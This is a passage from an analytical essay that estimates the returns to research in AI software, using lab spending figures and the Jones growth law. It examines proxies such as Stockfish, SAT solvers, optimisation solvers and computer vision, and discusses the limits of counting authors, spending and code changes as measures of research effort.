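Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public, is now an official source on the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that $8.945 billion as the total for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion. The total does not measure research, though its growth gives a rough idea of the pace. Press figures for 2025 put research and serving compute together at $6.8 billion. If the categories match, annualized spending rose 2.6-fold between 2025 and the first half of 2026, periods whose midpoints are nine months apart, which is about 3.6-fold a year. But annualized revenue rose about sevenfold between the same periods, so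 much of the additional computing power probably served customers.

Other large numbers in the filing are even less useful for this purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value, and that first-half cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. He puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but a commitment to buy computing power does not show what that power will be used for.

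OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but this doesn't show what the compute was used for. Epoch AI has also estimated OpenAI's total computing power from the electrical capacity of its data centres, but that estimate doesn't separate research, training and serving either.

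Accounts also record costs in ways that obscure changes in research effort. Amortisation spreads the cost of a purchase over several years, so a sudden expansion looks gradual. Epoch AI's staff cost figures include pay in shares, which can become more expensive when a company's valuation rises, even if the company hires nobody.

### An estimate from OpenAI's inputs

Ho and Whitfill nevertheless estimate r from the inputs of a single laboratory in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, as an alternative to counting published papers. They treat effective research input as the joint product of experimental compute, K, and labour, L. Suppose that 1 per cent more compute raises research input by ε per cent, that 1 per cent more labour raises it by 1 − ε per cent, and that everything has been growing steadily. Then

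r = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, compute and labour. Their values since late 2022 are 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. For efficiency they use 1.1, the familiar threefold improvement a year. With ε at 0.67,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96.

Ho and Whitfill estimate ε, the weight on compute, from OpenAI's budget. A laboratory that spends its money well will divide it between salaries and chips so that an extra dollar brings the same amount of progress in either use. If compute takes two thirds of the research budget, 1 per cent more compute costs two thirds of a per cent of the budget and should raise research input by the same percentage. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59 per cent. Leaving out staff who do no research,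 and adding pay in shares and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill use the average of the two figures.

The Chinese companies' accounts provide a check on the weight of 0.67 for compute. Research compute was 75 per cent of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72 per cent of Z.ai's. Excluding final training runs, using Denain and Wu's shares, lowers both figures to about 70 per cent. This counts all staff as researchers, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Still, 0.67 looks reasonable for these two companies, whose data were not used in the original estimate. It may be too low for OpenAI. If OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs, as You's estimate implies, and $700 million on salaries, the weight would be 0.87.

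The table gives r for different weights and different rates of software progress, with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for compute and staff.

| Software progress a year | Staff only (ε = 0) | ε = 0.59 | ε = 0.67 | ε = 0.75 | Compute only (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (0.7) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 3-fold (1.1) | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 6-fold (1.8) | 2.12 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
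| 10-fold (2.3) | 2.71 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

The weight makes little difference to r within the range that Ho and Whitfill consider plausible, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. The pace of software progress matters much more. With their inputs, r is above 1 whenever efficiency improves more than about 3.2-fold a year. Published estimates of that improvement fall on both sides of 3.2-fold, so the estimate of 0.96 is very weak evidence that r is below 1.

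Leaving compute out makes more difference than adjusting its weight. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 and gets 1.07. With Ho and Whitfill's combined input growth of 1.15, the top of his range, he would get 0.80. He deliberately leaves out experimental compute because his model concerns how AI replaces human thinking. But this means that one estimate can fall above 1 and another below it mainly because they use different definitions of research input.

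### What the estimate assumes

The formula requires steady growth, but Ho and Whitfill suspect that software progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. If it did, the period since 2022 is a poor basis for calculating a long-run ratio.

The argument for ε assumes competitive markets for chips and researchers. Whitfill and Wu point out that the chip market is not competitive, because Nvidia has a huge share of it. High prices alone would not invalidate the method, as long as a laboratory can buy as many chips as it wants at the going price, but shortages would. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips spends less on them than it would like, so compute's share of the budget understates how much additional compute would help. Cunningham and colleagues add that if a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, its budget still reflects what it believes they are worth, which is some evidence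 of their value but not a measurement of it.

The calculation also leaves out everyone who works elsewhere. If outside research made up a third of the relevant effort and grew by only 0.2 a year, the growth of total input would fall from 1.15 to 0.83, and r would rise to about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but a correction of this size would move the estimate across the threshold.

The figure of 1.3 for compute is the growth rate of OpenAI's spending, which understates growth in the amount of computation it can buy because chips improve. If each dollar bought a third more computation every year, g_K would be about 1.6 and r would fall to 0.82.

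All of this concerns r with both inputs growing, not the lower effective returns with a fixed stock of chips.

### Weighting every input by its share of spending

Cunningham and colleagues generalise the calculation to any number of inputs. They define the growth of research effort as

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

where L stands for researchers, E for experimental compute and K for inference compute used in research (not, as above, for experimental compute). Each S is that input's share of research spending. With only labour and experimental compute, this is Ho and Whitfill's denominator. The reason for using spending shares is the same in both papers.

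Outsiders could also use the formula to calculate g_R from total research spending. Total spending grows because the laboratory buys more of each input and because prices change. Subtracting the average change in prices, again weighted by spending, leaves the growth in quantities. A laboratory could therefore publish only its total research spending and a suitable price index, without revealing the separate budgets. No existing index is suitable, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not.

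For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute each triple every year. They leave out inference, since they think its share of spending is still low. When both remaining inputs grow at the same rate, their shares no longer matter, and g_R is ln 3. Efficiency also triples every year in their calibration, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The neat result comes from rounding three uncertain numbers to the same value, and other published figures could have been used just as well. With two thirds of the weight on compute, r would be 1.3 if staff doubled each year and compute grew 2.5-fold, the recent pace of chip sales. It would be 0.89 if staff tripled and compute grew 3.7-fold, as OpenAI's spending did.

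Inference could soon lower the estimate. A 100-fold rise in half a year corresponds to an annual growth rate of 9.2. If inference averaged just 2 per cent of research spending over those six months, g_R would rise from 1.10 to 1.26, and r would fall to 0.87 unless software progress had also sped up. Cunningham and colleagues think leaving out inference is defensible because their figure for software progress comes from a 2024 paper, before inference mattered. But that paper covers 2012 to 2023, and their input figures come mostly from later years.

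In their model, whether progress accelerates depends on the product of three quantities: r, how strongly better models add to research effort, and how strongly efficiency adds to capability. An r of 1 therefore has no special meaning in the model. They have almost no evidence on how strongly better models add to research effort.

### Why λ and β stay hidden

Even perfect figures for a few laboratories might give only the ratio of λ to β, because when growth is steady, any pair of values with the right ratio fits the data. Estimating λ and β separately requires data from periods in which efficiency and research input move differently.

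Pairs that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts when research input changes suddenly. If a laboratory that has been tripling its efficiency each year suddenly doubles its research input, a λ of 1 means that its growth rate doubles and efficiency at first improves ninefold a year, while a λ of 0.3 means that efficiency at first improves only about 3.9-fold a year. A forecast of the effect of AI suddenly adding a great deal of research effort therefore depends on λ itself as well as on r.

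Adding more laboratories to an analysis helps less than one might expect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors have all expanded quickly in the same few years and learn from each other's results. It would help to observe a laboratory that stopped hiring for a while, or lost access to chips, when the others did not. Analysts would also need to see how that laboratory's efficiency responded year by year, but they usually have only one average growth rate for the whole industry.

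Whitfill and Wu encountered a similar problem when they used 27 yearly observations from four laboratories to estimate how easily compute can replace labour in research. One version of their equation implied that the two inputs replace each other easily, but another, which added training compute as a control, implied that they hardly do so at all. Much of the variation in the data comes from companies scaling up training compute over time, which leaves little other variation to estimate from. Whitfill and Wu had also assumed that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the quantity they were trying to explain already contained the control. The second version fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but some of that fit follows from this assumption.

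To estimate λ and β separately, researchers need a technology whose efficiency they can measure at many dates and whose research input has grown rapidly in some periods and stalled in others.

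## Why use software research as a stand-in?

Analysts who cannot measure r well at frontier laboratories can measure it for another technology, called a proxy, and assume that AI research is similar. The choice of proxy can decide the forecast. If λ is 1, industry figures in the 2017 working version of the study by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and about 0.14 for one of two corn estimates. Once AI took over the research, progress on constant hardware would slow sharply if AI research resembled corn breeding and accelerate sharply if it resembled chip design. An analyst therefore needs reasons for choosing a proxy that do not depend on the resulting forecast.

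### What a usable proxy needs

The output has to make sense as a multiplier, because the Jones law describes proportional growth. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how much this assumption affects measured research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. Both assumptions fit the same data, and Guzey and colleagues conclude that the choice between them is arbitrary.

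The choice of unit is less arbitrary for AI forecasts because the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to inference efficiency. This makes the multiplier the right unit, whether or not it is a good way to count ideas.

The research input also has to be something that plausibly produced the output. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they could not construct a series that covered all the relevant research, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. In a young field, it is hard to decide which researchers to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that one could count the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. The narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and this lowers r.

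Corn shows how large the effect can be. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Under the Jones law, constant input and constant absolute gains imply a β of 1. Bloom and colleagues count research specific to corn and get a β of 4.5 or 7.2 for a similar period.

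Research input must also vary independently of output, since only r can be estimated when both grow steadily. If input never changes, as in Clancy's example, the data can be used to estimate β but not λ, because effort never rises. Why input changes also matters. When people join a project because it looks promising, rapid progress may be a cause of the extra effort as well as a result of it.

Finally, the work should resemble AI research. An analyst has to judge whether researchers in the two fields do similar things, can test ideas at similar speeds, and depend on equipment to a similar extent, because no statistical test can settle this.

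### The US economy

The best-known estimate of r is for the whole US economy. Bloom and colleagues measure output by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. For input, they start with national investment in intellectual property, which is mainly research and development but includes software, books and films. They divide this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth did not rise. On their figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

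In the published version of the study, β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, so r is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r from the yearly figures for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, so the growth-rate ratio is 0.27. They then fitted a version of the Jones law that allows for random fluctuations and got an r of about 0.25. At that value, doubling the country's research effort would eventually raise productivity by only 19 per cent.

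The fit gives a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, but with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5, these are close to guesses. The estimates are imprecise because productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. The American record has hardly any years in which research effort was unusually high or low for the level of productivity.

Erdil and colleagues use a rule of thumb to measure the loss. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their influence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ². Here that gives

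67 × (1 − 0.974²) = 67 × 0.051 ≈ 3.4.

The 67 years of data thus provide about as much information for separating β from λ as three years in which productivity and effort had moved independently. The Jones law has three unknown constants, θ, β and λ, so three observations would barely determine them even without noise.

The correlation alone would not prevent a good estimate of the ratio r. But when Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort affected productivity at all, they could not rule out that it had no effect (λ = 0). Allowing λ to differ from zero improved the fit, but if research had no effect, an improvement at least that large would still occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean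 that more research slows progress.

A law without research may do so well partly because American productivity, as Guzey and colleagues observe, has followed roughly a straight line since 1950, not an exponential curve. Setting λ to 0 and β to 1 in the Jones law gives dA/dt = θ, which makes A grow in a straight line. Productivity also rose only about 2.5-fold in 66 years, or one and a third doublings, which leaves little room to observe how progress changes as A rises.

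These results are not evidence that research has no effect. The data alone can't justify assuming that research drives productivity, but anyone who believes it on other grounds can restrict λ to positive values, which gives an estimated r of 0.25 with a standard error of only 0.06.

Productivity is a doubtful measure of technology. In the United States, it fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while, as Guzey and colleagues note, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16 per cent. Productivity also changes during recessions and when workers and capital move to firms that use them better or worse. There is little reason to expect an r estimated from productivity to apply to a laboratory that trains language models.

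### Chips, crops and drugs

Single technologies have clearer outputs. For chips, the r of about 5 comes from dividing transistor density growth of 35 per cent a year by research effort growth of about 7 per cent. Counting only the companies' semiconductor research reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold, which would put r at about 7. Most estimates for crops lie between 0.14 and 0.4. Bloom and colleagues count newly approved compounds for drugs and years of life saved for medicine more broadly. Neither count is a multiplier, so they report no β for either field. All three kinds of research also depend on slow physical processes, since new chips need production lines, new seeds need growing seasons and new drugs need clinical trials.

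### The case for software

Epoch AI calls software research "arguably the closest proxy" for AI research. It does not explain why, but there is a good case for the claim.

Progress in both chess engines and language models can be measured by how much computation it saves. Using software research as a stand-in therefore avoids having to convert another field's output, such as bushels of corn, into improvements in AI models.

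The work is also similar, since researchers in both fields change some code to test an idea, run it and compare the result with the previous version. Chan and colleagues describe AI research as primarily digital, with many clear measures of success, and give this as one reason why AI may automate it before most other work. That description fits chess engine development equally well. A chess engine developer can find out within hours or days whether a change helped, though a large AI training run takes much longer than a set of chess games.

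Software also improves so quickly that even a short record covers a lot of progress. In computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. That is about 13 doublings in ten years, ten times as many as in the US economy over 66 years. Economists developed the Jones law for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, and Ho and Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to applying it when research input grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. Using software data shortens the extrapolation, but it still goes well beyond anything people have observed.

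Some software projects keep public records of both progress and effort. Stockfish's developers estimate the gain from each update and log every test. Effort and progress are much less correlated for Stockfish than in the US economy, and Erdil and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that effort has no influence on progress.

Knowing that AI is software helps narrow the range for r only if r varies less among kinds of software than it does between industries as different as corn and chips. Erdil and colleagues give growth-rate ratios for five kinds of software, ranging from 1.45 for computer vision to 4.17 for programs that solve logic problems. The highest is about three times the lowest, whereas the figure for chips is 36 times the lower figure for corn. This is some evidence that software projects have more in common with each other than industries in general do. But five cases are few,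 and four of them measure effort by counting paper authors, so some of the similarity may come from the method.

The case for using software as a stand-in has weak points. Guzey and colleagues argue that a study of one product cannot show how innovation as a whole is going. A study of vacuum tubes might have found that improvements were getting harder to make, and would have missed the transistor. Chess engines have always had the same task, while AI laboratories have moved from predicting text to training models that reason at length before they answer. If new kinds of work keep ideas plentiful, an estimate of r from a single program will be too low for AI as a whole.

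Another difference is that a conventional program for solving logic problems has no training data to improve, so its record can't show the returns to improving data in AI research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better training data might account for most of AI's software progress. If so, such a program is a poor guide to that progress. The proxy also fails to match AI's need for computing power, and Epoch AI warns that software may have improved quickly in the past partly because hardware did.

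### Three levels of evidence

"Software research" covers three kinds of evidence that differ in how closely they resemble frontier AI research and in how good their records are.

| | Ordinary software | Public AI subfields | Frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Chess engines, solvers for logic and optimisation problems | Computer vision, reinforcement learning | OpenAI, Anthropic |
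| What researchers improve | Methods of search and calculation | Methods of training neural networks | Large models, their data and their training |
| Record of output | Stockfish: about 255 measurements. Solvers: one average rate over some 20 years | One average rate for each subfield | Conflicting estimates of the average rate |
| Record of research input | Stockfish: tests run each day. Solvers: authors of papers | Authors of papers | Partial figures for staff and compute |

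Ordinary software is the best-documented stand-in, but only because of Stockfish. Epoch AI calls frequent measurements of software progress the exception, and the solvers are no better documented than the AI subfields. Solver research also resembles frontier AI research less than work in those subfields does, since improving a logic solver does not normally involve training a large model or preparing a collection of text.

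Researchers in public AI subfields train neural networks, and frontier laboratories use some of their inventions directly. But ideas pass between subfields, which makes it hard to count the research relevant to any one of them. A count of language papers omits useful work on computer vision, while adding all computer vision papers would include many that had no effect on language models. And with only an average rate of progress, we can't tell whether efficiency rose faster in the years when more people were working on it.

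In one respect, data on ordinary software fit the theory better than data on the AI subfields do. The argument that r has a threshold of 1 uses inference efficiency, and measurements of chess engines and solvers also track how much computation a program needs to run. But the figures for computer vision measure training efficiency, and those for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, measure how much experience the program needs. Epoch AI notes that neither matches the theory exactly.

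Frontier laboratories do the work that forecasters care about, at least while people are the ones doing it, but their records are the poorest. Two METR researchers worked with Cunningham on the calibration that gave an r of 1. METR (2026) describes that calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and adds that laboratories have released much useful data in recent months and could release a good deal more.

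Analysts therefore have to decide how much similarity to AI research to give up for better data. Epoch AI puts most weight on Stockfish because it has the best data. That choice affects the conclusion, since the central estimate of r is a little below 1 for Stockfish but above 1 for the public AI subfields. The standard error for Stockfish covers only the uncertainty about r for Stockfish, not the chance that r is different for AI. The range of estimates from corn to chips shows how much r can differ between kinds of research.

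## What data exist on software research?

Most data on how fast software has improved come from researchers who set out to measure it. To do so, they had to hold something fixed, such as a test score or a set of problems. Data on research effort usually come from records kept for other purposes, such as databases of academic papers.

### Computer vision

Progress in computer vision is easiest to track on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet classified these photographs so well that interest in neural networks surged. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among the network's five best guesses for 79.1 per cent of the photographs. They trained each design from scratch, mostly using open-source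 code, and counted the arithmetic operations it needed to reach that level. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so training efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

This comparison uses only models that exist, but small choices in training change the measured gain. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs. If its training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule for the newer designs, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

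Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, retrained nothing. They collected published results for 124 models and fitted an equation in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. They left out new versions of old designs, because later software libraries may make an old design look better than it was. In their fit, a year of better methods adds 0.159 to a model's effective compute, measured in logarithms. Doubling the actual compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Better methods therefore do the work of a doubling in

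0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years,

or about 8 months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled data, the average was 9 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months. The 9-month figure is the one that Erdil and colleagues use to estimate r. Growth at one end of the interval is about seven times as fast as at the other, so uncertainty about output alone could change r sevenfold.

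Erdil and Besiroglu also used their equation to show how much the estimate depends on which accuracy target is fixed. The compute needed to label 60 per cent of the photographs correctly at the first guess halves every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent, it halves every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000-fold a year. Early designs could hardly have reached 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so a hard target makes nearly all of the improvement appear to come from better methods. An easy target understates the contribution of better methods, because old designs can reach it with a little more compute. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which may be one reason Hernandez and Brown found slower progress.

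The equation assumes a constant rate of improvement. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had few models from the early years, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was really constant.

### Reinforcement learning

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured how much experience programs need to learn. The main test was 57 Atari games. The target was set by DQN, a program from 2015, and was its median score across the games relative to human players. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames of play each later program needed to match that score. The number halved every 11 months. When the targets were the scores of stronger programs, the halving times were 10, 15 and 18 months. For simulated robots, halving times ranged from 5 to 24 months when programs received exact positions and from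 4 to 9 months when they received only images.

In this record, the score is fixed but the amount of computation varies. A program can learn more from each frame by updating its neural network more often, which takes more computation. Researchers made an existing program, Rainbow, more than ten times as sample-efficient on a smaller set of games just by changing its settings, but one such version used 32 times as much computation per frame. Sample efficiency can therefore rise while training efficiency falls.

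Progress was also uneven. Dorner found almost no progress in 2016, a burst after a new family of methods appeared in 2017, and no improvement on the full set of games between 2018 and the end of the study. An exponential curve fits these few years, but the trend can't continue for long. Extending the curve for one simulated walking task would imply that within six and a half years a program could learn to walk from a single frame.

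### Solvers for logic problems

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared two decades of progress in these solvers with two decades of progress in computer hardware by running modern solvers on a 1999 computer and old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each one solved.

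| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (siege, zChaff, Grasp; 1996 to 2003) | 37, 48, 73 | 93, 71, 76 |
| New solvers (MapleSat19, CaDiCaL, Glucose; 2016 to 2019) | 77, 98, 106 | 195, 190, 188 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each team solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware.

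To get a rate of progress from that conclusion, Erdil and colleagues combined it with the version of Moore's law in which hardware efficiency doubles every two years. If algorithms contributed as much as hardware, then the efficiency of SAT solvers also doubled every two years. Over two decades, that is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain.

The hardware step is the weak one, because Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and a solver that works through a problem one step at a time cannot use all of them. The clock speed of the 2019 machine was only about six times that of the 1999 machine. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran the same set of old optimisation programs on a computer from each generation and found that the newer computer was about 20 times faster. If SAT solvers gained as much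 from hardware, and algorithms contributed equally, the gain from algorithms would also be 20-fold, which is 4.3 doublings in 20 years, or one every 4.6 years. This would cut the estimate of r for SAT solvers by more than half.

The 4.6-year figure is at least based on running times, though it is not a measurement of SAT solvers either. It could be too slow, since "at least as much" allows for a larger contribution from algorithms. No one can convert a count of solved problems into a speed without knowing how long the unsolved ones would have taken. The old solver Grasp solved only three more problems on the new computer than on the old one, while siege solved 56 more.

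### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan, such as how much to ship along each of a thousand routes, when all the costs and limits are proportional to the quantities involved. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries, which usually makes the problem much harder.

Koch and colleagues ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. On the 56 linear problems that both generations could solve within a day, the new solvers were about nine times faster on average. A ninefold speedup is 3.17 doublings, so Erdil and colleagues divide 20 years by 3.17 to get a doubling time of 6.3 years.

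The speed-up was about 50-fold on 105 mixed-integer problems, a doubling every 3.5 years. Companies often sell one solver for both kinds of problem, so an analyst could reasonably choose either figure. With the same research input, the mixed-integer figure would give an r 1.8 times as high.

Both figures leave out the problems that only the new solvers could finish. No old solver could finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard mixed-integer collection within 24 hours, while the new solvers typically solved them in under two minutes. When Koch and colleagues include these problems and count each failure as if the solver had finished at the time limit, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Adding a penalty for failures can raise it above 8,000-fold. They therefore report the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately.

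The test also favours the new solvers in other ways. Their developers had tuned them on some of the test problems, and the solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once. Splitting work among cores shortens the running time without reducing the amount of computation, so the ninefold gain may overstate the growth of software efficiency.

Older studies suggest that progress in linear programming used to be much faster. Koch and colleagues cite work by Robert Bixby, a developer of two leading solvers, who found about a thousandfold gain from algorithms alone between 1987 and 2001. That is a doubling every 1.4 years, compared with every 6.3 years afterwards. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a slowdown of this size if improvements get harder to find. An analyst who had a count of researchers for both periods might learn more from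 the slowdown than from the average since 2001.

Mixed-integer programming has speed measurements for each solver release. Hernandez and Brown plot Bixby's measurements of successive commercial solvers on 1,892 problems and find that speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. They caution that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, and had an incentive to show rapid progress. Another study, which Koch and colleagues cite, compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of a single solver on 1,734 problems and found a 68-fold speedup, or a doubling every 2.6 years. More frequent measurements therefore do not settle how fast the field moved, because the estimated rate still depends on which problems are tested and how the results are averaged.

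### Wider surveys and newer records

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles data on SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. Grace suggested treating these estimates as optimistic, because people notice problems that are improving quickly and because problems with good measures may progress fastest. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, makes the same point about her data on mixed-integer programming.

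Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, examined 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, around half of all algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while the rest typically matched or beat Moore's law, at least on problems of moderate size. Ho and colleagues (2024) likewise found that efficiency often doubles every one to two years but that some fields stagnate. If analysts estimate r only from fields that did well, the average will be too high for software in general. This may matter less for AI because it is a fast-moving field, but a field can also move fast because many people work on it.

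Newer data on solvers exist, but nobody has compiled them into a long series of software efficiency. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers since 2019 from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, some of which now rank near the top of public benchmarks maintained by Hans Mittelmann. Saved copies of those rankings could extend the record beyond 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) says mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but this figure combines gains from algorithms and hardware. Those gains are also getting harder to separate, because developers now run linear programming on graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and this requires both new code and new hardware. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading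 solvers used graphics processors in 2020.

Public contests produce records more often. In DAWNBench, entrants trained an image classifier to a fixed accuracy as cheaply or as quickly as they could. Within about a year, the lowest cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Dorner points out that another early entry cost $1,113, which would make the gain 88-fold. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold over several years. Much of the contest's saving must therefore have come from cheaper cloud services, better chips and fuller use of them.

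Contests to train a small language model as fast as possible remove part of this problem when every entrant must use the same hardware and reach the same loss. Each new record then has a date and a running time. But entrants can still get faster by using the chips more fully, and a trick that saves time on a small model may save little on a large one.

### Counting authors and papers

For the four fields for which they have only an average growth rate, Erdil and colleagues measure research input with OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They count the different people who published on a subject, selecting papers by OpenAlex's subject codes, called concepts. Dividing each field's efficiency growth rate by its published growth-rate ratio gives the implied growth rate of these counts. In computer vision, for example, efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92 a year and the ratio is 1.45, so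 the number of authors grew at a rate of 0.64, or 89 per cent a year.

| Field | OpenAlex concepts | Implied growth in authors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | C31972630 (computer vision) and C108583219 (deep learning) | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | C97541855 (reinforcement learning) | 58% |
| SAT solvers | C6943359 (Boolean satisfiability problem) | 9% |
| Linear programming | C41045048 (linear programming) | 8% |

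At 89 per cent a year, the number of authors in computer vision would have risen almost 600-fold in a decade. The count includes only papers coded as both computer vision and deep learning, and few people in 2012 were writing about the two together. Much of the growth probably came from vision researchers who switched to neural networks. If their earlier work also contributed to progress, research effort grew far more slowly than the number of authors counted.

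The counts for the solvers have a different weakness. They grew so slowly that a small error makes a large difference to r. If the true growth rate of research input were 0.05 higher than the counted rate, the growth-rate ratio would fall by 38 per cent for SAT solvers but only 7 per cent for computer vision. A database that gets better at capturing recent papers could easily cause the opposite error, overstating growth by that much.

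Counting authors also treats different contributions as equal. Someone who uses linear programming to plan a railway timetable may count as much as someone who makes the solver faster, and a professor with one paper counts as much as a full-time specialist. Counting papers would give more weight to productive researchers, but the total would rise if people split the same work into more papers. Similarly, an author count rises when teams start listing more of their members.

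For linear programming, the output and the input come from largely different groups of people. Koch and colleagues measured commercial solvers, and say outsiders don't know exactly which features the companies added. OpenAlex omits developers who never publish, even if they produced much of the ninefold gain. If the number of these developers grew faster than that of academic authors, the published r is too high.

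### Code, spending and patents

Code repositories record who changed a program and when, so they can show effort by developers who haven't published papers. The chess engine Stockfish also has a public log of every test. But counting code changes gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new search method, and it misses ideas that failed before anyone submitted them. Companies that sell solvers keep their repositories private. The record also starts late. Fichte and colleagues recall that around 2000 neither version control nor public code platforms were popular among SAT researchers. The source code of siege, one of the solvers they tested, seems to be lost.

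Official statistics on business research go back much further and include companies that publish nothing. However, their categories cover whole industries, so they don't show spending on a field as narrow as SAT solvers. The national investment series that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy is broader still. Financial data on AI are somewhat more relevant. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, while investment through share offerings, mergers and acquisitions rose from $5 billion to $23 billion. Together they grew about fivefold, or 32 per cent a year. Using this total instead of the author count would more than double the estimate of r for computer vision. But it is a poor measure of research, because the money also paid for sales teams and for buying out earlier investors.

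Spending figures need a further correction when researchers' salaries rise. Suppose a company's research budget rises fourfold while salaries double, and the efficiency of its software also rises fourfold. With the budget as the input, r is 1, because budget and efficiency both doubled twice. But the higher salaries mean that the company's staff only doubled once, so with staff as the input, r is 2. Bloom and colleagues correct for this kind of change by dividing spending by earnings.

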